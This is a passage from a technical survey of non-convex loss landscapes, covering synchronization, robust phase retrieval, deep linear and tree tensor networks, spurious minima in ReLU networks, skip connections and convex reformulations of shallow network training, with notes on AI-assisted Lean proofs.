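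Ling (2026) shows in *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* that the landscape is benign if the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix L, which acts as the Hessian at the global minimum, is below a threshold that depends on d and k. The ratio excludes the d zero eigenvalues that come from rotating everything together. Noise raises this ratio. For d = 3 and k = 6, the new threshold is 1.47, up from 1.17 in Ling's earlier work, and the increase allows about 2.5 times as much Gaussian noise. For k = 5, the new threshold is 1.23, whereas the earlier theorem gave no guarantee.

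For d = 1 the threshold is exactly k, which is the best possible. For larger d, Ling constructs a spurious second-order stationary point at a ratio of 2k/(d + 1), which is 3 for d = 3 and k = 6. It is therefore unknown whether landscapes with ratios between 1.47 and 3 are benign, although Ling conjectures that they are.

In synchronization, we can also verify a candidate solution Z without a landscape theorem. We compute L from Z and the data. If LZ = 0 and L has no negative eigenvalue, then Z is a global minimum, however noisy the data are. When the noise is high, a global minimum can fail this check.

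### From idealized data to a finite sample

Some of these theorems apply directly to a finite set of measurements. Many others are proved in two steps, first showing that the population loss is benign and then that the empirical loss has the same shape. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, give a general tool for the second step. For smooth losses with p parameters and n samples, they prove under technical conditions that the gradients of the population and empirical losses differ by at most about √(p log n / n) everywhere in a bounded region, and so do the Hessians.

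Where the population gradient is clearly nonzero, the empirical gradient must then be nonzero too, and where the population loss clearly curves downward, so does the empirical loss. If, in addition, no Hessian eigenvalue is close to zero at any critical point of the population loss, the critical points of the two losses match one to one once n exceeds a constant times p log p. Minima correspond to minima and saddles to saddles. Mei and colleagues use such arguments to prove that the empirical loss has a single local minimum in certain classification and regression problems. For a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, they find two local minima, which differ only in the order of the clusters.

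The condition on eigenvalues excludes losses with a continuous valley of minima, such as ½(xy − 1)², or f(U) when U has several columns that can rotate together. These losses need a separate argument, such as one based on restricted isometry. The bound is also weak when the model has as many parameters as samples. Mei and colleagues extend their results to that case only when most of the true parameters are zero.

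### A benign population loss with bad minima in the sample

Phase retrieval often has to cope with a few measurements that are badly wrong, and squaring the errors would give these a great deal of weight. Robust phase retrieval averages absolute errors instead:

Fₙ(x) = (1/n) Σ |⟨aᵢ, x⟩² − ⟨aᵢ, x*⟩²|.

The absolute value has a kink wherever an error is zero, so this loss is not smooth. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) show in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* that the second step of the usual proof fails for this loss, even when the measurements are Gaussian and error-free.

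The population loss is benign. For a signal x* of length 1, its critical points are x* and −x*, the origin, and a sphere of radius about 0.44 at right angles to x*. The origin is a local maximum, and at every point of the sphere the loss has a curvature of about −1.57 in the direction of x*. But in any fixed dimension d of at least 4, the probability that the empirical loss has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as the number of measurements n tends to infinity. The expected number of such minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1), which is linear in n when d = 4.

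The cause is easiest to see in the authors' one-dimensional example,

H(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The average value of c is zero, so the population loss is −t², which has a maximum at 0. In any actual sample, c is positive with probability 1/2. Close to zero, c|t| is then larger than t², so the maximum becomes a local minimum. With 10,000 samples, c is typically around 0.01 in size. When it is positive, the dip is about 0.01 wide and 0.000025 deep. More samples make the dip smaller but no less likely. A smooth random term would not have this effect: adding ct instead of c|t| only moves the maximum to c/2.

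In robust phase retrieval, each measurement creates a kink in the loss along a surface. Where d of these surfaces cross, the loss can rise in every direction, as H does at zero. Wang and colleagues find enough such crossings near the sphere of saddles, in a region that shrinks toward the sphere as the number of measurements grows.

Training can avoid bad minima even when they exist. In four dimensions, with between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the paper's random problems had a spurious minimum. But in 100 dimensions, a noisy descent method started near the saddle sphere usually recovered the signal once there were more than about four measurements per dimension. Something other than a benign landscape must explain this success, and the paper leaves open what does.

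A failure would also show in the final loss here, because the population loss is about 0.94 near the saddle sphere and zero at the true signal. This check doesn't work when some measurements are corrupted, which is the case absolute errors are meant to handle.

A guarantee proved for idealized data therefore does not cover the loss used in training, which needs its own proof. If that loss has kinks, collecting more data cannot replace the proof. ReLU networks also have kinks, so a benign population loss would not be enough for them, although the counterexample does not show that their empirical losses have bad minima. Smoothing the loss can avoid the problem. In *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval*, Zheng and Xue (2024) round off the kink in the absolute value and prove that, with high probability, the resulting loss has no spurious minima on a finite set of exact measurements. They also prove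 that the landscape is benign when a small share of the measurements is arbitrarily wrong.

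## Linear networks and tensor networks

The matrix problems above multiply at most two factors, while a neural network passes its input through many layers. The simplest model with many layers is the deep linear network, which multiplies an input v by a chain of k weight matrices:

v ↦ Wₖ ⋯ W₂W₁v.

Without nonlinear functions between the layers, the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the network computes only linear functions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, note that people rarely use linear networks in practice for this reason. Theorists study them because their loss is still non-convex in the weights. The running example ½(xy − 1)² is the loss of a linear network with two layers of one unit each, and adding layers to that network shows how depth alone affects the landscape.

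### No spurious minima at any depth

In 1989, Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum is global for a two-layer linear network trained with squared error. Their theorem, as restated in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016), requires that the output be as wide as the input, that the hidden layer be narrower than both, and that certain matrices computed from the data be invertible or have distinct eigenvalues. Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the result holds at every depth, and Kawaguchi proved it. For two layers, *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* (Zhu, Soudry and colleagues, 2018) removed every assumption except that the training inputs span the input space. It also proved that all the saddles are strict, so the two-layer landscape is benign.

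*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) gives a simpler proof for deep linear networks. If the narrowest layer has p units, the network can produce exactly the matrices of rank at most p, so we can compare training with choosing such a matrix directly. The proof shows that every local minimum of the network's loss has the same value as a local minimum of the direct problem, and that the direct problem has no spurious minima.

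An example shows why the direct problem has no local minima that aren't global. Suppose a network must reproduce three-dimensional inputs through a single hidden unit, and the inputs have variances of 3, 2 and 1 along three perpendicular axes. The network can keep only one direction. Keeping the second axis is a critical point with an average squared error of 3 + 1 = 4. Tilting the kept direction by an angle θ toward the first axis lowers the error to 4 − sin²θ, so this point is a saddle. Keeping the first axis gives the global minimum, an error of 3.

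Extra layers add no minima because some weights can change without affecting the output. For example, the three-factor loss ½(wxy − 1)² is the same at (ε, ε, 0) as at the origin, since the product wxy is zero at both points. But the slope in y at (ε, ε, 0) is −ε², so the loss falls if y increases slightly and rises if y decreases. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the origin is a saddle.

These theorems apply to squared error. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) extends the result to every convex differentiable loss, provided that the hidden layers are wide enough not to limit the rank of the product of the weight matrices. It also shows that the result can fail if the loss is convex but not differentiable.

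### What depth changes

The origin is a strict saddle with two weights but a flat one with three or more. To see what this costs, suppose that k weights all start at 0.01 and follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. Their common value s grows at the rate (1 − sᵏ)sᵏ⁻¹, which gives these times:

| Number of weights | Loss near the origin | Time for s to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ − s² | 4 |
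| 3 | ½ − s³ | 98 |
| 4 | ½ − s⁴ | 5,000 |
| 10 | ½ − s¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so at a step size of 0.1, two weights need about 40 steps and four weights need about 50,000. The delay depends heavily on the weights' starting values. Ten weights that start at 0.5 reach 0.9 in a time of only about 32.

The saddles of the three-factor loss fill the three coordinate axes, because every point with at least two zero weights is critical. At (w, 0, 0), the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −|w|. Every saddle except the origin is therefore strict, but this eigenvalue approaches zero near the origin, so no single negative upper bound on it holds for all the strict saddles.

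*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2024) classifies the critical points for matrices of any size and networks of any depth. Its conditions for telling strict from non-strict saddles involve the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices. On the axes above, the corresponding partial product is w, the weight left after removing the two zeros. A critical point that fits a weaker direction of the data and drops a stronger one is always a strict saddle, because tilting the weaker direction toward the stronger one lowers the loss at second order. Non-strict saddles occur where the network has fitted the strongest directions and dropped the rest.

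### Weight decay in deep linear networks

Weight decay turns some of these saddles into local minima. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) shows that at every critical point all the layers have the same singular values, apart from a fixed scaling. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. The problem then splits into a separate scalar problem for each direction of the target. The network can drop each direction or, if the penalty is small enough, fit it at one of two sizes.

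With three or more layers, a critical point is a local minimum if the network fits some number of the target's strongest directions at the larger size and drops the others. It is a global minimum only if each choice is the best one for its direction. A target with five sufficiently strong directions therefore has six kinds of local minima, from fitting none to fitting all five. Almost all other critical points are strict saddles, and non-strict saddles appear only at exceptional values of the weight decay penalty. With two layers, weight decay creates no spurious minima.

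Kamber and Parhi prove that, for almost every target matrix, all global minima have the same product and therefore compute the same function. The exceptions are targets with a singular value exactly at a threshold, which depends on the depth and the penalty. For three layers and the penalty in their earlier example, the threshold is about 2.48. The best network drops a direction with a singular value of 2.47 but fits one with a singular value of 2.49 at about half its size. A tiny change in the target can therefore cause a large change in the trained function, even though all global minima compute the same function on either side of the threshold.

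Weight decay also limits how sharp the minima can be. Without it, the minima of ½(xy − 1)² include (1, 1), where the largest curvature is 2, and (100, 0.01), where it is about 10,000. Kamber and Parhi prove that when the layers are single numbers, weight decay makes the curvature the same at every global minimum, again outside the exceptional cases. For matrices, they prove that each layer has the same overall size at every global minimum and give a lower bound on the total curvature.

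Uniqueness supports claim 4 of the safety argument, that all global minima behave alike. But weight decay makes claims 1 and 5 harder to establish, because it adds spurious minima and makes the function at the global minimum a shrunken copy of the target.

### Tree tensor networks

Linear networks cannot represent even an AND gate followed by an OR gate. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a larger class that can. Their weights sit at the nodes of a tree. Each node receives vectors from its children or directly from the input, and returns a vector that depends linearly on each of them when the others are fixed. The bond dimension is the length of the vector passed along an internal edge. A node with one input is an ordinary matrix, so a chain of such nodes is a deep linear network. A node with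 two inputs can multiply them, which a linear network cannot do.

This is enough to build logic gates. Encode the bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). Given vectors (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), an AND node returns

(a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, a₁b₁),

which is (0, 1) only when both inputs encode 1. An XOR node, which detects whether exactly one input is 1, returns (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀). Every other gate with two inputs works the same way and needs eight weights. By connecting such nodes, a tree tensor network can compute any read-once Boolean formula, meaning one that uses each input variable at most once. A formula with s gates needs s nodes and a bond dimension of 2.

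Each variable can be used only once because a tree network cannot send a value to two places. Furman and colleagues point out that neural networks with bilinear activations, which multiply pairs of signals, are equivalent to tree tensor networks with an added copying operation. Their theorems do not yet cover copying.

### Why minimum-norm local minima are global

The main theorem is that, if the target is realizable, every local minimum that is a minimum-norm point is a global minimum with zero loss. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all weight settings that compute the same function. For example, on the curve xy = 1, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are minimum-norm points.

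The proof uses spare capacity in the network. At a minimum-norm critical point with a nonzero error, some internal edges carry fewer independent directions than their bond dimension allows. Each of these edges has an unused direction, which the tensors at both ends map to zero. Take a connected group of such edges, joining N nodes, and move all N tensors by an amount t along the unused directions. Moving only some of them would not change the output, because a tensor that had not moved would map the new signal to zero. Moving all of them adds tᴺU to the output, where we can choose the pattern U so that it reduces the error R. The loss then changes by

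tᴺ⟨R, U⟩ + ½t²ᴺ‖U‖²,

apart from a constant factor. Since ⟨R, U⟩ is negative, the loss falls for small t, and the point cannot be a local minimum. At the origin of the three-factor loss, N is 3 and the unused directions are the weights themselves.

We can check the minimum-norm condition one edge at a time, by testing whether the two tensors joined by the edge have equal weight in every direction of the edge. For ½(xy − 1)², the test is x² = y². Training that starts at a minimum-norm point and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps stays at minimum-norm points.

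Furman and colleagues support the condition by noting that weight decay drives training toward balanced weights exponentially fast. But their theorem describes the loss without a penalty, and weight decay adds one, which changes the landscape. Chen and colleagues' result shows that the penalized loss can have spurious minima even on a chain of three nodes, the simplest deep case of a tree.

The guarantee is weaker for points that are not minimum-norm. From any point with nonzero error, there is a continuous path along which the loss never rises and eventually falls. Before reaching a minimum-norm point, the path may cross a long level stretch where the gradient cannot be used to tell which way to go. Spurious minima can exist on such stretches.

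Furman and colleagues used language models to write formal proofs of two results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. One is the main theorem, and the other shows that every critical point above the global minimum has an edge with spare capacity. Writing the formal proofs exposed one gap, the case where the target is zero, which they fixed. They reviewed the formal statements and definitions themselves. The formal proofs do not cover the descent path or the results on parity below.

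### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs all its conditions, and spurious minima can appear when any of the following fails:

- Minimum norm: Furman and colleagues construct a spurious minimum in a network with three leaves around a central node. The central node has extra weights that do not affect the output. Any small attempt to add the missing part of the target activates them, and the new errors outweigh the improvement.
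- Exact realizability: if every bond has dimension 1, the problem becomes finding the best rank-one approximation of a tensor. For tensors with three or more indices, this problem has spurious minima for typical targets, although for matrices it has none.
- Squared error: with other losses, even a two-layer linear network can have spurious critical points if its hidden layer is narrow.
- Tree shape: networks whose nodes form a ring can have spurious minima, even with far more weights than the target requires.

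The theorem also concerns the population loss, which here averages the error over every possible input, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ cases for 64 input bits. Furman and colleagues argue that training on random batches behaves like noisy descent on this loss, but they prove nothing about the landscape for a fixed finite sample. Filling in a tensor from a sample of its entries is a harder version of matrix completion, which already needed an extra assumption about the hidden matrix.

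### Parity: no bad minima, but no fast training

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A tree of XOR gates computes it, so tree tensor networks with bond dimension 2 can represent the parity of any subset of the inputs. In 1998, Kearns proved that no algorithm can efficiently learn which subset a parity uses from statistical queries, which return averages over the data with a small error. The gradient of the population loss consists of such averages, so gradient descent cannot learn every parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of input bits.

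Different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. If we write each parity's output as +1 or −1, then for any function with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. So at most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with that function. If query answers are accurate only to 0.001, each query rules out at most a million candidates. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ candidates, so the worst case takes about 10²⁴ queries. Even if each step computed a million gradient entries, training would need about 10¹⁸ steps.

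This is a limit on methods that use only averages. Someone who knew the target was a parity could find the subset from little more than 100 exact examples by solving linear equations. The theorem also concerns an unknown member of a class, so it does not imply that any single known parity is hard to write down. It applies to neural networks too, because ReLU networks with width proportional to n can represent every parity.

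The main theorem also covers parity targets, so spurious minima cannot explain the difficulty for minimum-norm training. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles are responsible. For the parity of all n bits, they examine the point where every weight is ½. There the network outputs (½, ½) for every input, so odd and even get the same score. If any leaf node keeps these weights, its two inputs have no effect on the output, and the remaining bits carry no information about the parity. The loss can therefore fall only if all n/2 leaf nodes and the root change together. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss falls by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1).

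With 64 inputs and a distance of 0.1, this bound is 10⁻³³ times the constant, which may depend on n. The paper calls this a saddle of order at least n/2 and conjectures that the true order is n − 2, which it checks numerically for 4 and 8 inputs. It does not prove that training from an ordinary start comes close to this saddle, or show how long training would stay there.

The point would also pass the second-order endpoint check, as any flat saddle does. Furman and colleagues call the landscape "conditionally benign", but it is not fully benign because this saddle is not strict. Comparing the loss with its minimum would catch the failure, because the average loss at this point is 1/8 and the minimum for a realizable target is zero.

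Claim 1 of the safety argument can therefore hold for every realizable target while claim 2, that training reaches a minimum in a feasible time, fails for some. Any model class that can represent all parities contains such targets, whatever its landscape, so a guarantee of fast training by gradient descent must restrict the targets as well as the landscape. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz give one such restriction in their work on tree-structured Boolean circuits, which requires local correlations that parities lack. Practical tasks presumably have some helpful structure of this kind, since networks do learn them, but Furman and colleagues leave open what it is.

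## ReLU networks: where bad minima appear and what removes them

Deep linear networks have no spurious minima. Putting ReLUs between the layers, so that negative numbers become zero, is enough to create them.

To see how, put a ReLU into the running example. The model now returns v·ReLU(wx), the target is ReLU(x), and the input x is a standard Gaussian number. This is the simplest case of the teacher–student setting, in which a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels and a second network, the student, trains to reproduce them. Half the average squared error is

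- ¼(vw − 1)² when w is positive;
- ¼(v²w² + 1) when w is negative.

For positive w, this is half the old loss ½(xy − 1)², with v and w in place of x and y. For negative w, the student responds only to negative inputs and the teacher only to positive ones, so the loss is lowest when the student outputs zero. Every point with v = 0 and w negative is a spurious local minimum with a loss of ¼. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, a negative w never becomes positive. Training can also fail from a positive w. If v starts negative and larger in size than w, then w shrinks to zero and training stays stuck at a loss of ¼. If the starting values of v and w are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, training fails from five in eight starts.

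### Bad minima, from one neuron to any width

Bad local minima were known before ReLUs became popular. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) showed that they can occur even with one neuron that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With d inputs and n examples, the neuron's squared error can have (n/d)ᵈ local minima, with n/d rounded down, so ten inputs and a hundred examples can produce ten billion. The curve is nearly flat far from its center, so examples of very different sizes can each create a separate dip in the loss, and dips along different inputs combine in every possible way.

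Their construction needs examples that no setting of the weights fits exactly. If some setting does fit them exactly, the loss never falls as the weights move away from it in a straight line, and there are no spurious minima. Auer and colleagues also show that every smooth increasing activation function has a matching loss that makes the single-neuron problem convex. For the logistic function, this is the cross-entropy loss now standard in classification.

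Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, built on this work to construct data for which a single neuron with d weights has 2ᵈ local minima, with one good and one bad option for each weight. If a random start is equally likely to fall on the good or bad side for each weight, one start in 2ᵈ leads to the best minimum, or about one in a million with 20 weights.

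In 2018, Safran and Shamir found bad minima without choosing the data to cause trouble. Their inputs were Gaussian, the teacher's weight vectors were orthogonal, and the student was as wide as the teacher. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, describe the proof, which resembles the endpoint checks discussed earlier. Gradient descent proposes a point, and a computer verifies that the gradient there is at most ε, that the loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction, and that a bound B on the third derivatives holds nearby. At a distance τ from the point, the loss must then be higher by at least

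τ(λτ/2 − Bτ²/6 − ε).

If this is positive for some τ, the loss is higher all around the point than at the point itself, so there is a local minimum nearby. The smallest teacher in these proofs had six neurons.

Bad minima of a simpler kind occur with ordinary finite datasets. Take the three data points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) fits exactly. If every neuron has a bias large enough to keep it active on all three inputs, the network computes a straight line through that range, and it still does after any small change to its weights. The best straight line is the constant 2/3, with an average squared error of 2/9, so a network that computes it in this way is at a spurious local minimum, however many neurons it has. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have such minima for almost all practical datasets. In 2024, Christof and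 Kowalczyk extended the result to deep networks with a single output, any activation function with a straight segment, and every target that is not a straight-line function.

Networks with smooth activation functions can also have bad local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) constructs one for sigmoid networks of any width. At this minimum, every hidden neuron has the same weight and bias, so the network computes only what one neuron could. According to Sun and colleagues, this refuted a claim from the 1990s that spurious minima disappear once a network has as many hidden neurons as training samples. The original proof had shown that, after an arbitrarily small change to the parameters, there is always a descending path to a global minimum, which does not rule out flat local minima. However, the counterexample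 relies on specially chosen labels.

### How often training gets stuck

Existence proofs do not show how much these minima matter in training. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied this in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* for Gaussian inputs and orthogonal teachers, with every output weight fixed at 1. They tracked only the inner products among the student's and teacher's weight vectors, which follow exact equations for any number of inputs.

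The final losses clustered at discrete levels. Each level corresponds to a number of student neurons that point away from the teacher neurons they should match. The remaining neurons adjust to offset the error, and this keeps the misdirected ones from turning around. For a teacher with 17 neurons, 10,000 random starts ended as follows:

| Misdirected neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
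|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

One extra neuron destabilizes every minimum with a single misdirected neuron. Minima with two or more misdirected neurons can survive in a new form that also uses the extra neuron. The success rate with 19 neurons is uncertain, because a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper gives 77.5 percent for ordinary gradient descent and 99.5 percent when the output weights are also trained.

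Huang and colleagues found the levels by assuming a symmetric pattern in the weights, so there is no proof that their list is complete. A failed run is still easy to recognize here, because its loss stays above zero. The team also tried constraining the student's weight vectors to be orthogonal and equal in length. This constraint rules out the bad minima they had identified, because the other neurons can no longer change size to compensate. However, the constrained runs had not settled after 12 million steps.

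### Width and bad valleys

For a finite dataset, enough width guarantees a downhill path from every point. A bad valley, or spurious valley, is a connected region of parameter settings below some loss level that contains no global minimum. Sun and colleagues review a theorem that rules out bad valleys in networks of any depth if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training samples. The theorem requires a strictly increasing activation function, so it doesn't cover the ReLU. A related theorem covers all continuous activation functions, including the ReLU, but rules out only bad basins, which are bounded regions with higher loss all around them.

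Width helps because, when the last hidden layer is wide enough, its output vectors for the samples are typically linearly independent. The output weights alone can then fit any labels, and a loss such as squared error is convex in those weights.

This is weaker than having no spurious minima. Suppose the only training sample has input 1 and label 1, and the network is again v·ReLU(wx). With one sample, one neuron is wide enough for the theorem on basins to apply. The loss is ½ wherever w is negative, so every such point is a spurious local minimum. These points do not lie in a bad valley, because one can make v positive and then raise w past zero without increasing the loss. But the gradient and Hessian are zero on this plateau, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, and these points pass the second-order endpoint check.

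The required width is also impractical. Each token a language model learns to predict counts as a sample, so training on ten trillion tokens would require a layer of ten trillion units. With even one unit fewer than the number of samples, any set of distinct one-dimensional inputs has some choice of labels and activation function that produces a strict bad minimum. For much wider networks, gradient descent provably reaches zero loss, because such networks behave almost like linear models during training.

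### Adding one neuron

Another approach is to change the network and its loss. *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) adds an exponential neuron a·exp(w·x + b) to the output of a two-class classification network and a penalty λa²/2 to the loss. If some setting of the original network's parameters classifies every training example correctly, then at every local minimum of the new loss, a is zero and the original network is at a global minimum of its own loss.

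To see why, let c be the sum over the examples of exp(w·xᵢ + b) times the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. The new loss has derivative c + λa with respect to a and ac with respect to b. Both derivatives are zero at a critical point, so a must be zero. If c were nonzero for some nearby w, a small a of the right sign would lower the loss. So at a local minimum, c must be zero for all nearby w. When the inputs are distinct, this is possible only if the slope is zero on every example.

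This works for a loss that becomes flat once the network classifies an example by a safe margin. But the logistic loss, a standard choice, always has a nonzero slope. Sun and colleagues state the theorem for this loss and claim that a local minimum exists, but the argument above shows that there is none at any finite setting. Every local minimum is then global only in the sense that there are no local minima.

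Kawaguchi and Kaelbling extended the method in 2019 to regression and to more than two classes. They also pointed out that the extra neuron can turn an old bad minimum into a path to infinity. Suppose the original network is stuck at an output of 0 on its only sample, whose label is 1, and the loss is half the squared error with λ = 1. With the best a for each b, the new loss is

½ / (1 + e²ᵇ).

The loss falls from ¼ at b = 0 to about 0.00002 at b = 5, but reaches zero only in the limit as b goes to infinity. The original network still outputs 0, and the exponential neuron produces the entire output, so a training loss near zero would not be evidence that the original network had learned anything. The exponential neuron's output can also become enormous on inputs far from the data.

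Paths to infinity also exist in unmodified networks. For the three-factor loss ½(wxy − 1)², setting w = −1/k, x = √k and y = 1/k makes the loss fall toward ½ as k grows, although the global minimum is zero. Sun and colleagues describe a network of squared ReLUs with a special weight penalty that has neither bad minima nor such paths. The network needs more hidden units than training examples.

### Adding a linear skip connection

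A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to a later output. Zimmermann and colleagues study a version that adds a trained linear function b·x to the output of a network with one hidden layer. This removes the bad minimum in the one-neuron example, because the network can still produce the right answer when its neuron points the wrong way. With b = 1, its output is ReLU(−x) + x, which equals ReLU(x).

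The general argument starts from the identity

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

Every ReLU network without biases is therefore a network of absolute values plus a linear function. When x changes sign, the absolute values stay the same and the linear function flips. For Gaussian inputs the two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and the loss without a skip splits into

L = L_abs + ⅛‖Σ sᵢwᵢ − Σ tₖvₖ‖².

Here L_abs is the loss of the absolute-value networks, sᵢ and wᵢ are the student's output weights and unit-length directions, and tₖ and vₖ are the teacher's. Without a skip connection, the same neurons must fit both the linear and absolute-value parts, but with one, b can fit the linear part whatever the neurons do, leaving only L_abs. Since |z| = |−z|, a neuron that points in exactly the opposite direction to a teacher neuron fits it as well as one that points in the same direction.

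The main theorem covers teachers with positive output weights whose directions all lie in one plane. If the student has a linear skip and at least as many neurons as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss. In the proof, each neuron points along a line through the origin. At a bad minimum, every student neuron would have to lie on its own line, with a teacher line between each neighboring pair. If the student is wider than the teacher, there are too few teacher lines to separate the student lines. If the widths are equal, the arrangement is possible, but the paper gives an explicit direction in which the loss curves downward, so the point is not a minimum.

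Without the skip connection, extra width may not remove bad minima. The paper's counterexample is a teacher with two inputs and three neurons at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, each with an output weight of 1. A three-neuron student has a strict bad minimum with neurons at about 320°, 190° and 65°. Splitting the neuron at 65° into any number of copies leaves the function unchanged, and the point remains a local minimum because moving the copies apart does not lower the loss. So there is a bad minimum at every width from three upward. Its loss is about 0.004 by the paper's formulas, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero, so it could be hard to notice with noisy labels.

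The theorem is far from practical networks because it requires Gaussian inputs, a single hidden layer and no biases. It also does not rule out bad minima where some of the student's output weights are negative. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem still holds when the directions do not lie in a plane, which would extend it to teachers like those of Huang and colleagues. But their proof uses the order of lines around a circle, and they know of no substitute in higher dimensions. For finite samples, they prove only that a bad point cannot be the lowest within a fixed distance if the inputs are close enough to Gaussian. This still allows small dips like those that Wang and colleagues found in robust phase retrieval.

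Another theorem in the paper shows that at every local minimum with non-negative output weights, with or without the skip, each active student neuron lies in the span of the teacher's neurons. So if neither network has a skip and the teacher's output doesn't depend on some direction of the input, the student's output doesn't depend on it either, for any possible input. This holds even at the bad minima, which makes it a small example of what claim 4 of the safety argument requires, a fact about behavior that is true wherever training ends.

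### Proofs found with AI

AI systems did much of the mathematical work behind the skip-connection paper. Between July and September 2026, the authors used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and find proofs. One agent searched the literature for an equation from the proof and found that it also describes a thin elastic ring bent by forces at separate points. The authors use this analogy to explain their argument. The authors chose the questions, broke them into smaller problems and decided which directions to pursue. The project used about 60 weekly allowances of high-end AI subscriptions.

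At first, AI judges checked proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, but the judges made mistakes, so the authors switched to Lean. For the equal-width case, the AI search produced a long trigonometric calculation that the authors repeatedly failed to turn into a readable proof. The paper outlines the argument and leaves the full calculation to Lean.

Furman and colleagues had published their Lean-checked landscape theorem for tree tensor networks a month earlier. They propose that results about simplified models should increasingly come with machine-checked proofs, partly because later work can then reuse the definitions and lemmas. AI systems wrote the formal proofs in both projects, and in the skip-connection project they also helped discover the results.

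Two papers are too few to measure a trend, but theorems of this kind will probably accumulate faster because the models are small, computers can test conjectures numerically, and Lean can reject a faulty proof even if the system that wrote it is untrusted. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intend, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

Faster proof search may not extend these results to deep networks. The skip-connection proof relies on an exact formula for the average product of two neurons' outputs, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that this formula has no counterpart for networks with more than one hidden layer.

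## Training shallow networks as convex programs

Another way to deal with bad minima is to rewrite the training problem without changing the network. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) found a convex problem with the same minimum as training a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay. Their theorem holds for any finite training set, so it applies directly to the real loss rather than an idealized one. But the convex problem can have an extremely large number of variables.

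### From neurons to a convex program

The network has m hidden neurons and returns Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(uⱼ·x) for an input x. Let the rows of the matrix X be the n training inputs, and let y be the vector of labels. Training with weight decay of strength β minimizes

½‖Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(Xuⱼ) − y‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

This is not convex, for two reasons: the ReLU, and the multiplication of α by u.

The ReLU is manageable because, on a fixed dataset, there are only finitely many patterns of which samples a neuron is on or off for. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) gives the example of the inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). Only four of the eight conceivable patterns occur, because the first two inputs point in the same direction and always switch together.

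We can write a pattern as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each sample where the neuron is on and a 0 for each sample where it is off. While the neuron keeps this pattern, its output on the data X is DXu, which is linear in its weights u. The weights that produce the pattern are those with (2D − I)Xu ≥ 0, which is one linear inequality per sample.

Substituting v = αu removes the multiplication, since a neuron with positive α contributes αDXu = DXv. For a given v, weight decay is smallest when α and u have equal size, and the neuron's penalty is then β‖v‖. This group penalty acts on the length of the whole vector rather than its square, so it tends to set entire vectors to exactly zero. Neurons with negative α work the same way, with w = |α|u and a minus sign in front of the output.

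Two neurons with the same pattern and sign can merge by adding their vectors. The output stays the same, and the penalty cannot rise because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. One v and one w per pattern are therefore enough. If the possible patterns are D₁, …, D_P, the training problem becomes

minimize ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

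Every part of this is convex. To recover a network from the solution, we create one neuron for each nonzero vector:

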